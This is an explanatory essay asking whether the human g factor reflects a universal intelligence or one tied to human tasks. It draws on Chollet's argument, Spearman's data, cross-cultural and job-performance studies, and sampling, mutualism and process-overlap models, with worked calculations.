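# Is human general intelligence universal, or tied to human tasks?

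## The question and the g factor it starts from

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists summarise this pattern with a statistic called the g factor, or g. Many interpret it as a sign of general intelligence, a capacity to learn and solve many kinds of task. It is less clear how far that capacity extends. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) asked whether the human g factor is universal, that is, whether it would "generalize to every possible task in the universe".

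Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, set out two answers and what each would mean for AI. If universal intelligence exists and the human mind is one implementation of it, AI has a single target, the algorithm that human brains already run, and reverse-engineering the brain could be the shortest way to it. That would make the field "close-ended: a riddle to be solved". If human intelligence is instead a broad but ad hoc ability that carries over to tasks relevant to humans and to little else, AI is an "open-ended, fundamentally anthropocentric pursuit", and its researchers have to work and measure within some particular range of tasks.

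The labels describe the research field, though the pairing can look backwards because a universal ability sounds like the open-ended one. The search for a universal algorithm would end when somebody found it, but without such an algorithm there is always another range of tasks to build for. Chollet holds that human intelligence is ad hoc. Someone could agree with him about human minds and still doubt what he infers from it about AI, so the two claims need separate tests.

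### The terms

In Chollet's formal scheme, a task is a source of situations and a rule for scoring responses to them. Chess is a task, and a board position is one situation within it. A learner trains on some situations and then has to respond to others.

The scope of an ability is the set of tasks on which someone claims it works. In Chollet's technical version, a task is within a learner's scope if some course of training would enable the learner to do it well enough, and if the evaluator gives the task a value above zero. Scope therefore includes tasks the learner can't do yet, so chess is within the scope of a child who has never seen a chessboard. The value condition is subjective. An evaluator who cares only about human-like intelligence gives no value to tasks outside human experience, so those tasks are out of scope however well the learner might do them.

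A prior is an assumption about the world a learner has before seeing any data on the task. Chollet takes his human examples from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology. According to that theory, people start life assuming that objects hold together and do not vanish, that some things are agents with goals, that small collections can be counted and compared, and that space has distances and directions.

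He also defines a way to measure priors. Take the shortest program that does a task well enough, and call its information content H(S), the length of the shortest description from which a computer could reproduce it. Then let the computer consult the learner's initial state L, before any training, and call the shortest description that now suffices H(S | L). The learner's prior for the task is the proportion saved:

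(H(S) − H(S | L)) / H(S)

The value is 0 if the initial state doesn't help at all and 1 if the solution follows from it with nothing added. A learner's prior is therefore always relative to a task. Excellent assumptions about navigating a savanna may have a value near 0 for another problem.

An ability is universal if it covers every possible task. Chollet counts a task as possible if something could practically tackle it within our universe. This set is much smaller than the one in the no free lunch theorem, which shows that all learning or search methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible problems. By that standard, nothing beats random search, including humans. Chollet thinks the theorem doesn't settle the question about g, because problems in our universe, with its particular laws of physics, are not distributed uniformly.

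In Chollet's sense, an ability is ad hoc if its breadth follows the range of tasks relevant to humans. Such an ability may be very broad, although "ad hoc" ordinarily suggests something improvised and narrow. A definition or measure of intelligence is anthropocentric if it takes human tasks, abilities or values as its point of reference. Scope comes in degrees, so an ability could also extend well beyond ordinary human concerns without being universal.

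### Spearman's discovery

The g factor is calculated from correlations between test scores. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two sets of scores go together. If the pupils in a class rank in the same order in French and mathematics, the two rankings correlate at 1. The correlation is near 0 if a pupil's rank in one subject doesn't help predict their rank in the other, and negative if pupils who do well in one tend to do badly in the other. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3, which is quite respectable in psychology, accounts for only 9 per cent.

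The English psychologist Charles Spearman (1904), in *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, looked for correlations between abilities that seemed to have little in common. He tested how well the 24 oldest children at a village school in Berkshire could tell apart shades of grey, weights and musical tones, and compared the results with their teacher's ranking of their cleverness. He also asked the oldest child to rank the others for common sense out of school. At a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow, he had 33 boys listen to 48 pairs of tones on a single-stringed instrument and write down which tone in each pair was higher. The gap between the tones narrowed from 20 vibrations a second to one. He compared these results with the boys' examination ranks, adjusted for age, and a ranking of their musical ability.

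Every correlation in his table for the preparatory school was positive. The bottom row holds factor loadings from a modern analysis of the same figures.

| | Classics | French | English | Maths | Pitch | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | | |
| Maths | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 | |
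| Loading | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The pitch correlations with school subjects come from the 22 boys who were taking music lessons. Spearman left out the other eleven because practice made a large difference to pitch test scores. With all 33 boys, the correlations are lower (0.39 between pitch and mathematics, for instance) but still positive.

Psychologists now call this result the positive manifold. It means that scores on all the mental tests in a battery correlate positively with one another. Psychologists have found it many times since, in far larger samples than Spearman's. It is a tendency across a group, with plenty of individual exceptions. Spearman himself remarked that the best musician in the school was far from standing high intellectually.

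A factor is a hypothetical quantity, varying from person to person, that statisticians introduce to account for a set of correlations. A test's factor loading is the correlation between scores on that test and the factor. If one factor accounts for everything that two tests share, the correlation between the tests equals the product of their loadings. French and mathematics have loadings of 0.88 and 0.75, whose product is 0.66, and their correlation in Spearman's table is 0.67. For English and pitch, the product and the observed correlation are both 0.54. All fifteen products are within about 0.06 of the observed correlations, so a single factor fits the table rather well.

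Spearman concluded that all branches of intellectual activity draw on one common function, or group of functions, and that each also has its own specific element. His estimates of the loadings were higher than those in the table because he corrected them for errors of measurement. He gave 0.99 for classics, 0.94 for pitch, and only 0.44 for telling weights apart. The reasoning behind the correction is sound, since two rough measurements correlate less well than the things they measure. He divided the observed correlation by a figure for how well different gradings of the same ability agreed. But with so few children, the corrections were unreliable. Two of the corrected correlations were 1.01 and 1.04, which are impossible for true values, and he averaged them with results from another method to reach 1.00.

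Spearman named his law the "Universal Unity of the Intellective Function". He used "universal" to mean that the common function appeared in every intellectual activity he had tested. His claim was about schoolwork, tones and weights, and he said it needed much more evidence. Chollet uses "universal" to cover every task the universe could present, and Spearman's evidence has no bearing on whether intelligence is universal in that sense.

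Even within schoolwork, one factor did not fully explain the scores. Spearman noticed that two Latin exercises had something in common that they did not share with two French ones. Later psychologists found so many such clusters that the leading models now arrange abilities in layers, with specific skills at the bottom, broad abilities such as visual or verbal reasoning above them, and g at the top.

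### How much of the variation g accounts for

Reports on human test batteries usually attribute 40 to 50 per cent of the differences between people to g. A short calculation shows that the tests don't need to correlate strongly with one another to produce a share this large.

Suppose *k* tests all correlate with one another at the same value *r*, and their scores are rescaled so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. The total variance is then *k*. The first principal component, which is similar to a factor, is the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of this total as possible when the squared weights must add up to 1. If *r* is positive, every test gets the same weight, 1/√*k*, because all pairs of tests are equally correlated.

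The plain sum of the scores has a variance of *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*: the tests contribute 1 each, and each of the *k*(*k* − 1) ordered pairs adds *r*. Applying the weights divides this by *k* and leaves 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. The component's share of the total is therefore

(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*

For four tests that correlate at 0.3, this comes to 1.9/4, or 47.5 per cent. So a component can account for nearly half of the variance in a battery even though each test accounts for only 9 per cent of the variance in any other.

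Real correlations differ from pair to pair, but the formula still works as an approximation if *r* is their average. In one Scottish sample, adults took the eleven subtests of the WAIS-R, a standard intelligence battery. The correlations ranged from 0.14 to 0.72 and averaged about 0.42. The formula gives 47 per cent for that average, compared with 48 per cent from the actual loadings.

The share also depends on the number of tests. With *r* still at 0.3, ten tests give 37 per cent, and the figure falls towards 30 as the battery grows. Akama (2022), in *Correlation matrix of equi-correlated normal population*, proved a version of this for sample data, in which the first component's share converges to the common correlation as the number of variables and the sample size grow together. In a small battery the share exceeds the correlation because it includes variation specific to single tests.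 Four uncorrelated tests would still yield a first component with 25 per cent of the variance, because each test contributes a quarter of the total.

A common factor leaves out the variation specific to each test. Akama notes that a population with equal correlations fits a one-factor model. In the four-test example, each test has a loading of √0.3, about 0.55, so the factor accounts for 30 per cent of the variance, compared with 47.5 per cent for the component. Whether g "explains" half of the variation therefore depends on which of the two the writer has calculated. Neither figure shows what produces the correlations, and psychologists still disagree about that.

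Both figures also describe differences between people. A person's g score is their standing relative to others who took the same tests, not an ability to solve problems. When Chollet asks whether g would generalise, he must mean the ability he assumes underlies it, and in places he treats human general intelligence and the g factor as the same thing. They are different, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

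### Why the question matters more in AI than in psychology

Psychologists could use g for a hundred years without asking about Venus or eleven-dimensional puzzles. As Chollet points out, psychometrics, the measurement of mental abilities, concerns only humans and human experience. Psychometricians compare people with one another, so a task that no human could do would be useless as a test item, since everybody would fail it and it would reveal no differences. Test-takers also share roughly the same innate priors, so the designer rarely has to spell those out.

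Machines do not share that common background. A person who plays chess well must have learned it, which is evidence of an ability they could have applied to other things. Chollet's counterexample is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its engineers had built knowledge of chess into it, and neither the program nor what they learned from making it was much use beyond similar board games. In his view, developers can get a high score on almost any known task by building in enough prior knowledge or supplying enough training data, so the score is weak evidence of what else the machine could learn.

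An AI researcher therefore has to say which tasks count before claiming that a machine is generally intelligent. If intelligence is universal, the natural measure is an absolute one, such as that of the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent over all computable environments. Chollet rejects such absolute scales and wants researchers to measure machines against people on tasks that matter to people. He grants that very different intelligences could exist and be worth having, but he starts with human tasks because they are, for now, the only tasks on which researchers can meaningfully assess intelligence.

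## What intelligence tests show about the reach of g

A wide range of human tasks measure g. Spearman first studied schoolwork and the ability to tell tones and weights apart, but by 1927, in *The Abilities of Man*, he held that any task requiring mental work measures g to some degree, a principle he called the "indifference of the indicator". An examiner can therefore estimate someone's g with synonyms, number series or puzzles with shapes. The content matters only because some tests correlate with g more strongly than others.

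A short calculation shows why content might matter so little. Suppose again that *k* tests all correlate at *r* and that a single factor accounts for this, so that each test has a loading of √*r*. The covariance of the plain sum of the scores with the factor is *k*√*r*, and the variance of the sum, as before, is *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)*r*. The correlation between the sum and the factor is therefore

√(*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

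If each pair of tests correlates at *r* = 0.3, a single test correlates with the general factor at 0.55, the sum of ten tests at 0.90, and the sum of forty at 0.97. The abilities specific to a synonym test or a shape puzzle average out if the tests are varied enough.

The principle risks being unfalsifiable, because if some task fails to correlate with the rest, a defender can always say that it didn't require mental work. But it does suggest that test batteries built separately, out of different tasks, should all measure the same g, and psychologists can check this.

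### The same g from different batteries

Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, checked this with 436 adults from the Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart. The participants were aged 18 to 79, came from several countries, and included 128 pairs of twins, along with spouses and other relatives. During a week of assessments, they took three batteries with a total of 42 tests. The tasks included making anagrams, mentally rotating shapes, working out relationships in a family tree, thinking up new uses for objects and putting pictures in chronological order. All three batteries tested vocabulary, but no task appeared in exactly the same form twice.

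The researchers extracted a g factor from each battery and estimated the correlations between the three factors at 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. A model with a single g for all 42 tests fitted the data about as well as the model with three.

Some earlier evidence for a stable g was much weaker than it looked. Other researchers had extracted g from one set of tests by several statistical methods and found that the results correlated at 0.93 or more. Johnson and colleagues point out that a 1938 theorem makes this nearly automatic, because two weighted sums of the same positively correlated scores will agree closely if all the weights are positive. The theorem does not guarantee such agreement between sums from different sets of tests.

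The near-perfect correlations are between factors, which the model estimates after setting aside whatever is specific to each test. People's actual total scores correlate less strongly. Under the equal-correlation assumption above, totals from two ten-test batteries would correlate at only 0.81 even if the same factor lay behind both.

The tests also varied widely in how well they measured g. The family-tree test had a g loading of 0.85 and the vocabulary tests 0.81 or 0.82, while a test of tracing a path through a grid of dots had a loading of 0.31. Johnson and colleagues estimate that g accounts for perhaps half of the variation in mental ability, and they warn against treating the rest as noise. For instance, memory span and skill with numbers produced correlations across batteries that g did not explain.

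Johnson and other colleagues repeated the comparison in *Still just 1 g* (2008), with five batteries and a very different sample, 500 Dutch seamen of similar age. These batteries had many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. Nearly all the correlations between g factors were at least 0.95. The exceptions, the lowest of which was 0.77, all involved the Cattell Culture Fair Test, which consists of four very similar puzzles about completing patterns.

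That exception shows that the method can produce a lower figure. It also suggests that the indifference of the indicator has a limit, since a battery of four similar puzzles measures g mixed with whatever skill those puzzles share. Floyd (2013) raises the same worry about the tests psychologists use. Test developers typically have room for no more than ten tasks, and they choose different ones, so the general factor may differ from one test to another.

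### Samples from 31 non-Western countries

Both samples consisted entirely or mostly of people who had grown up with schools and tests, so g might be a product of Western life. Warne and Burningham (2019), in *Spearman's g found in 31 non-Western nations*, looked for existing data that could test this. According to a summary by Fradera (2018), *New cross-cultural analysis suggests that “general intelligence” is a human universal*, they used data sets with at least four cognitive tasks from countries where less than half the population was White or European. Most of the tasks were standard, but others came from research on child development or suited local conditions. One measured how willing children were to handle unfamiliar toys after watching someone use them.

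Their search produced 97 samples with 52,340 people. Before they saw the data, they chose rules for deciding how many factors to extract, because that choice can make g artificially easy or hard to find. The first analysis produced a single factor in 71 samples. In 23 of the other 26, it produced several correlated factors, which a second analysis reduced to one, bringing the total to 94 of 97. The first factor accounted for 45.9 per cent of the variance on average, much as in Western samples.

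Warne told his employer, Utah Valley University, that he and his coauthor had deliberately looked for samples in which g would be least likely to appear if it were peculiar to the West. Some of the data came from researchers who doubted that g exists or matters much, and nearly all of those data sets also yielded a g factor.

Some samples are more informative than others. The median sample had only 170 people, and in almost two thirds of the samples all or most participants were under 18. In one sample the first factor accounted for 86.3 per cent of the variance, but this is weak evidence of how far g reaches because the tests were few and similar. Warne explains in his notes on the annotation site Hypothesis (2019) that the battery had four measures, three of them written and verbal, and that all the correlations were between 0.72 and 0.89. If they averaged 0.8, the previous section's formula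 for a component's share would give 85 per cent.

Fradera points out that finding a general factor in each data set doesn't prove that it is the same factor everywhere, though he thinks that is the obvious explanation. Better evidence comes from giving people in different cultures the same tests and checking whether the tests group the same way and whether their loadings match. Wilson (2023) reviewed 57 such studies and judged that they strongly supported a common structure of abilities across cultures, although some showed only that the tests grouped the same way, while others showed that the loadings matched too.

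Warne and Burningham conclude that g is "likely a universal phenomenon in humans". This third sense of "universal", besides Spearman's and Chollet's, concerns which people show a g factor, not which tasks they can handle. We could test every person on Earth and still learn nothing about a task that none of them attempted.

### School and work

The g factor also extends beyond intelligence tests. Kaufman (2012) compared the g measured by cognitive tests with the g measured by school achievement tests. The two correlated at 0.83 on average, ranging from 0.77 to 0.94 by age and generally higher among older pupils. They are not identical, but a pupil's standing on one is a good guide to their standing on the other.

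It is harder to tell how well intelligence tests predict performance at work. Psychologists usually correlate test scores with supervisors' ratings of employees, and for two decades the standard figure was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) traced the origin of that figure in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. The average correlation in the underlying studies was 0.28. Hunter raised it to 0.36 to allow for errors in the supervisors' ratings, much as Spearman had corrected his own correlations, and then to 0.51 to correct for restriction of range.

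If an employer hires only people with high test scores, the employees' scores bunch together and correlate less with anything else. This problem is called restriction of range. Hiring the top half of applicants on the test alone, for example, reduces the spread of scores to 60% of what it was. But nobody in the studies behind the 0.51 got a job because of the test. The US Employment Service mostly tested people who already had their jobs, and when it tested applicants, it did not give employers the scores.

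Scores might still fall within a narrow range if employers had used another method that favoured the same people, but the effect is small unless the two methods correlate very highly. Sackett and colleagues calculated that Hunter's correction would require a correlation of at least 0.80, while the highest they could find between different hiring methods were around 0.50. They dropped the correction, added other studies from the United States and Europe, and estimated the correlation between test scores and job performance at 0.31. By their estimates, structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions, predict performance better, at 0.42.

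Using only data from this century, Sackett and other colleagues put the correlation at 0.22 in *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023). Squaring the three correlations shows that g accounts for 26, 10 and 5 per cent of the variation in job performance. Some psychologists think the revision is premature, and object that leaving out a correction is also a subjective decision, one that lowers the estimate. Even so, the correlation remains positive across a great variety of jobs, which means that g extends to most paid work but accounts for only a small part of how well people do it.

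### Why trained skills reach less far

Psychologists use the term "far transfer" for cases where practice at one task improves performance at others that have little in common with it. The evidence for far transfer is poor, although the wide correlations among abilities might lead one to expect it.

Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet (2017), in *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, used meta-analyses to pool the results of many studies of chess lessons, music lessons and exercises for working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it). Trained children made small to moderate gains on other cognitive and academic tests, but the gains were smaller in better-designed experiments, such as those that also gave the comparison group a new activity. Sala, Gobet and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, pooled earlier meta-analyses, including some on video games.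 Working-memory training improved performance on similar memory tasks, but its average effect on unrelated abilities, like that of the other kinds of training, was zero after they adjusted for placebo effects and the tendency of journals to publish positive results.

These findings are compatible with the positive manifold. A correlation shows whether people who do well on one task also tend to do well on another, whereas a training experiment tests whether improving at one task makes a person better at another. Skill at chess and skill at algebra may correlate because people who learn quickly pick up both, even though chess lessons don't teach algebra.

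So the breadth of g is not the breadth of any acquired skill. If human intelligence is very general, its generality has to lie in the ability to learn each new thing more or less separately. This agrees with Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. It also makes the view that human intelligence is universal worth considering, because a mind might be able to learn any task even though none of its skills transfers far.

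### Chollet's argument from how psychologists choose tests

All this evidence concerns human tasks, and Chollet argues that it could hardly be otherwise. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Intelligence tests contain only tasks that humans can perform, and that they readily recognise and understand.
2. Psychologists accept a test as valid when its scores predict success at things humans value, such as school.
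3. The g factor represents what success on all these tests has in common.
4. So the g factor cannot show that human intelligence reaches beyond tasks of this kind.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and test designers choose more narrowly than it requires. David Wechsler, who devised the best-known battery in the Minnesota study, chose subtests partly so that people would not find them tedious or irrelevant. All three batteries were designed to cover a wide range of human abilities. Johnson and colleagues left out a test of aesthetic judgement because they considered it not directly relevant to cognitive ability. When three such batteries produce the same g, this is good evidence that the choice among human tasks matters little, but it isn't evidence about tasks that no psychologist would choose.

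The second premise supports Chollet's conclusion less than he suggests. Factor analysis uses only the correlations between tests, so a test could have a high loading on g even if it predicted nothing anybody cares about. Human values have their influence earlier, when psychologists choose which tests to develop and keep using. They certainly affect the evidence from school and work, where researchers measure success by exam results and supervisors' ratings.

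The third premise holds whatever lies behind the correlations, since they are correlations between the tasks in the battery.

The conclusion would hold even if psychologists chose tasks less selectively. If they added a task that everybody fails, its scores would not vary, so they could not correlate with scores on other tests, and the g factor from those tests would not change. The positive correlations among tests (the "positive manifold") would therefore be the same whether human ability ended just beyond the tested tasks or extended to every task.

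This means that nobody can cite g as evidence either that human intelligence is universal or that it is ad hoc. Chollet needs other grounds for claiming that it is ad hoc, and he starts with an analogy.

### The analogy with physical fitness

Chollet expects that if people took varied fitness tests, such as a 100-metre sprint, a marathon, swimming, sit-ups and basketball throws, their results would form clusters, as mental test results do. Lung capacity, for example, would link some of the tests. He also expects all the results to correlate positively, producing a physical g factor that matches what people ordinarily mean by being fit.

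Being very fit does not mean a person can handle any physical task. Human bodies cannot function on the surface of Venus, in the atmosphere of Jupiter or in interstellar space, and they are not adapted to most of the Earth's oceans. Chollet adds that their range is still remarkable. Bodies that evolved for running on the East African savanna can climb Everest and play basketball, because evolution favoured adaptability. He thinks human cognition follows "strictly the same pattern", being far more general than the problems that guided its evolution but very specialised compared with everything that could exist.

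The analogy works well as a counterexample because it shows that a general factor does not imply unlimited generality. Chollet presents no data on athletes and relies on intuition for the correlations, but this hardly matters, since the argument only requires that such a factor could exist. Venus also illustrates the problem of zero spread. Without protection, an athlete and an invalid would both die there, so a fitness factor could not be used to distinguish a world that is hard for humans from one that is impossible.

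The analogy is weaker as an argument that minds are limited in the same way. A body's limits come from its materials, and training changes those limits only slightly. A mind can learn new concepts and methods, and people have used this ability to get past the limits of their bodies by building submarines and spacecraft. Perhaps some tasks are beyond the human mind, as surviving on Venus is beyond the human body. The analogy makes that easy to imagine, but someone who believes in universal intelligence will say that minds, unlike bodies, have no such limits.

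### Tasks newer than the species

The best reply to Chollet is that g also appears on tasks people invented long after humans evolved. Participants in the Minnesota study worked out square roots and picked out misspelled words. School subjects and modern jobs are just as new in evolutionary terms. Warne, in his notes on Hypothesis, mentions research showing that video game performance correlates with intelligence test scores. If general intelligence were a set of adaptations to life on the savanna, it would be odd for it to extend to spelling and video games. The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa has argued that general intelligence evolved to deal with novel problems.

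The reply succeeds against a narrow version of the ad hoc view, which says that human ability extends only to the kinds of problem our ancestors faced. Chollet doesn't hold that version. He calls it remarkable how far human abilities have outgrown their origins, and gives piano-playing and linear algebra as examples. But he denies that their range is unlimited, and spelling tests don't show whether he is right about that.

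People also tend to keep new tasks that suit them. They invented writing systems, school curricula and games for other people to use. A script that no child could learn to read would die out, and a game that no one could play wouldn't sell. So a task can be recent and still suit the human mind very well, much as a bicycle is recent but suits the human body.

Some people learn quantum mechanics, although nobody designed the behaviour of electrons to suit human learners. This kind of case is probably the most promising evidence that g has a wide reach, but even here physicists chose problems they could make progress on and developed notation that people could use. A better test would choose tasks by a rule that does not depend on what humans find learnable, and would score people against the best possible performance instead of against one another. Intelligence batteries do neither, but some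 experiments on unfamiliar tasks come closer.

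## Why scores on different tests are correlated

Scores on different mental tests correlate positively, but the correlations alone don't show why. *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, 2006) distinguishes two easily confused meanings of g. The first is a statistical index that summarises the correlations, just as a pupil's average exam mark summarises the marks without causing any of them. Hardly anyone disputes g in this sense. The second is something in people that causes the correlations, and psychologists have argued about that since Spearman.

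Factor analysis can't show which of the two explanations is right. If every correlation in a table is positive, it is mathematically guaranteed to be possible to extract a general factor that correlates positively with every test. Finding such a factor therefore adds no evidence beyond the positive correlations themselves.

### One cause behind every test

Spearman thought the cause was a kind of mental energy that people used in all intellectual work and that some had more of than others. Later psychologists proposed causes that are easier to measure, including how quickly or efficiently the brain processes information, working memory capacity, brain size and how easily neural connections change. Lee (2026) gives attention control a similar role, as a constraint that regulates lower-level mental mechanisms. If one such quantity affects performance on every test, people who have more of it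 will tend to do better on all of them.

Brain measurements partly support this. The condition of the white matter, the fibres that connect brain regions, is one of the more promising candidates, but it explains only 10 per cent of the variation in the general factor, according to *Process Overlap Theory* (Kovacs and Conway, 2016). Another proposal attributes differences in intelligence to a network of regions in the parietal and frontal lobes, but it is unclear whether a network is a single cause. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) counts it as one, whereas *Evolving networks of human intelligence* (Savi, Marsman and van der Maas, 2021) compares the proposal to a theory with no general cause, because it emphasises interactions between regions.

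Brain damage is harder to reconcile with a single ability. Some injuries impair spatial abilities and spare verbal ones, while others do the reverse. Kovacs and Conway argue that if people used the same ability to answer vocabulary questions and to rotate shapes in their heads, an injury could not impair one without the other. They make a similar point about the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century. Scores on some reasoning puzzles rose by as much as 15 points in a generation, but scores on vocabulary and mental arithmetic rose by only 2 or 3 points in half a century. Defenders of a general ability can reply that injuries and social change affect the specific abilities that each test requires in addition to g. That is possible, but they still have to find the general ability in the brain.

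Some of the best-known defenders of g never considered it an ability. The psychologist Arthur Jensen held that g reflects differences in the speed, efficiency or capacity of the brain's operations and is not itself one of those operations. Borsboom and Dolan (2006), in *Why g Is Not an Adaptation*, explain the distinction with birth weight. Suppose differences in birth weight cause differences in health, athletic ability and chances of survival, and nobody can weigh babies. A statistician could correctly infer a common cause from the correlations between these outcomes, but birth weight isn't a mechanism people use to run or fight off disease.

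A single cause of the correlations would be evidence of a universal ability only if it were a mechanism that could be applied to any task, and most of the candidates are not mechanisms. If speed were the whole explanation, people with faster brains would do better on every test that humans can do, much as a fast computer beats a slow one on every program installed on both. But what the computers can do at all depends on their programs, and nobody could work out from the difference in speed which programs those are. The same applies to brain size and white matter. Working memory and attention control come closer to being such mechanisms, although what varies between people is how much they can hold in mind or how well they resist distraction.

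### Many small processes

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a British contemporary of Spearman's, showed that a general factor can appear when there is no general cause. His explanation is now called sampling theory.

In a simple model, the mind consists of a large number *N* of small processes. Each has a variance of 1 across people, and they are independent, so being good at one doesn't make a person more likely to be good at another. One test requires a random share *p*₁ of the processes, and a second test requires a random share *p*₂. A person's score on each test is the sum of their values on the processes it requires.

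Every process that a test requires adds 1 to the variance of its scores, so the two variances are *Np*₁ and *Np*₂. Only processes common to both tests add to the covariance, and on average there are *Np*₁*p*₂ of them. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

*r* ≈ *Np*₁*p*₂ / √(*Np*₁ × *Np*₂) = √(*p*₁*p*₂)

If there are 1,000 processes and two tests each draw on 300 of them at random, the tests share about 90. The correlation between their scores is then 90/300, or 0.3. A battery of such tests would have a clear g factor even if there were no general ability.

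The formula also reproduces the pattern that Spearman took as a sign of one common function. Each test has a loading of √*p*, so the correlation between two tests is again the product of their loadings. French has a loading of 0.88 in Spearman's table and music has 0.65, so on Thomson's model French would require about 77 per cent of the processes and music about 42 per cent. Scores on a test correlate at √*p* with the sum of all *N* processes, so in this model a person's g is that sum.

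Kovacs and Conway cite mathematical work showing that no statistical method can distinguish sampling models from models with a single cause, so critics of sampling models have looked for other evidence. Van der Maas and colleagues list three objections from Jensen and Hans Eysenck. First, some very narrow tests have high g loadings, although they presumably require few processes. Second, scanning a display and scanning one's memory seem unrelated but correlate strongly, while repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards correlate only modestly. Third, if all tests required large random samples from one pool of processes, brain damage should impair performance on all of them, but its effects are often very specific. Kovacs and Conway use the same kind of injury as evidence against a general ability, so the third objection is a problem for both sides.

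If Thomson was right, the limits of human intelligence depend on which processes are in the pool. A task that required a process outside the pool would be impossible for everyone, however high their g. The pool may contain the processes needed for any task, but the correlations can't show whether it does, because *N*, the number of processes, cancels out of the formula. A pool of a thousand processes would produce the same g factor as a pool of a billion.

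### Abilities that help one another grow

Van der Maas and his colleagues proposed that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated during childhood because each helps the others to develop. Better short-term memory helps a child to develop better strategies, for instance, and better strategies make short-term memory more efficient. They called this mutualism, a term from ecology, and adapted equations that biologists use for interacting species. The level *x*ᵢ of each mental process grows at the rate

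d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

where the sum runs over all the other processes *j*.

The first term describes how a process would develop on its own. *K*ᵢ is a limit set by biological resources, such as the size of the neural system involved, and *a*ᵢ is a growth speed. While *x*ᵢ is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth accelerates. As *x*ᵢ approaches *K*ᵢ, the bracket shrinks to 0 and growth stops, which produces an S-shaped curve. The second term adds the growth that comes from other processes. The weight *M*ᵢⱼ is how strongly process *j* helps process *i* grow, and is the same for everyone.

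In an adult, growth has stopped. Setting the whole expression to zero and simplifying gives

*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from all the others. The growth speeds have dropped out, as have the levels at which the child started.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes each. They drew the limits independently, so that a person with a high limit for one process was no more likely to have a high limit for another, and set every weight to 0.05. The resulting abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a model with a single factor fitted them well. The algebra shows why. With these weights, each ability is proportional to its own limit plus 0.2 times the sum of all 16 limits. That sum is part of every ability. An ability therefore depends on its own limit with a weight of 1.2 and on each of the other 15 with a weight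 of 0.2, and the correlation between any two abilities is

(2 × 1.2 × 0.2 + 14 × 0.2²) / (1.2² + 15 × 0.2²) = 0.51

Another simulation had no mutual help, but its limits correlated at 0.5, as they might if they shared a single cause. The resulting correlations looked almost the same as those with mutual help. With neither mutual help nor correlated limits, they were close to zero.

So g is an index in this model too. One simulated person may have a high average because of high limits for memory, and another because of high limits for language. The model can also produce the layers of abilities that psychologists find in real data. When the researchers made the weights larger within groups of four processes (0.08) than between groups (0.02), four broad abilities emerged with g above them.

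A weakness of the model is that it is rather sensitive to small changes in *M*. If all weights equal *M*, the average ability is 1/(1 − 15*M*) times the average limit. That is 4 times the limit when *M* is 0.05, but 40 times when *M* is 0.065, a value the researchers used elsewhere to make g settle early in life. When *M* reaches 1/15, the abilities grow forever. Versions of the equation with random noise avoid this, but it would be surprising if child development depended on such precise values.

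Mutualism can accommodate the poor record of far transfer, even though it seems to predict that practice at one thing should help with others. In the model, adult levels depend only on limits and weights, so practice that raises an ability without raising its limit has no lasting effect. Even if training did raise the limit, every other ability would gain only a sixth as much as the trained one. Training experiments are therefore a poor way to test the model.

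The mutualism model explains how existing abilities become correlated, but not where a new kind of ability comes from. Its equation contains a fixed list of processes, and both terms are multiplied by *x*ᵢ, so a process that starts at zero stays at zero, however strong the others are. This property comes from population biology, where a species that is absent from a lake cannot multiply there, and it is not a discovery about minds. The model therefore doesn't show whether a mind in which every skill makes others easier could keep extending its reach, which would favour universality.

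### Shared executive processes

Kovacs and Conway's process overlap theory keeps Thomson's idea that tests draw on overlapping processes, but drops his assumption that each test draws on a random selection of them. Many kinds of tests require executive processes, which people use to control their attention and manage the contents of working memory. Tests also require processes specific to a domain, such as words or shapes. As Burgoyne (2022) explains, the shared executive processes make scores on all tests correlate, and the domain-specific processes make scores on similar tests correlate more strongly with each other.

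Suppose every test requires ten independent processes that contribute equally to the score, and four of them are executive processes that all the tests share. A verbal test and a spatial test have only those four in common, so their scores correlate at 0.4. Two verbal tests that also share three verbal processes correlate at 0.7. In a battery of such tests, all the scores would be positively correlated, with stronger correlations among the verbal tests and among the spatial tests.

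In this simplified example, g would be the sum of the four executive processes, which is fairly close to a single cause. In the actual theory, tests need not all require the same set of processes. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021) describes a number of executive processes, with different tests drawing on overlapping sets of them. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that IQ is an index of specific abilities and does not reflect an underlying general one.

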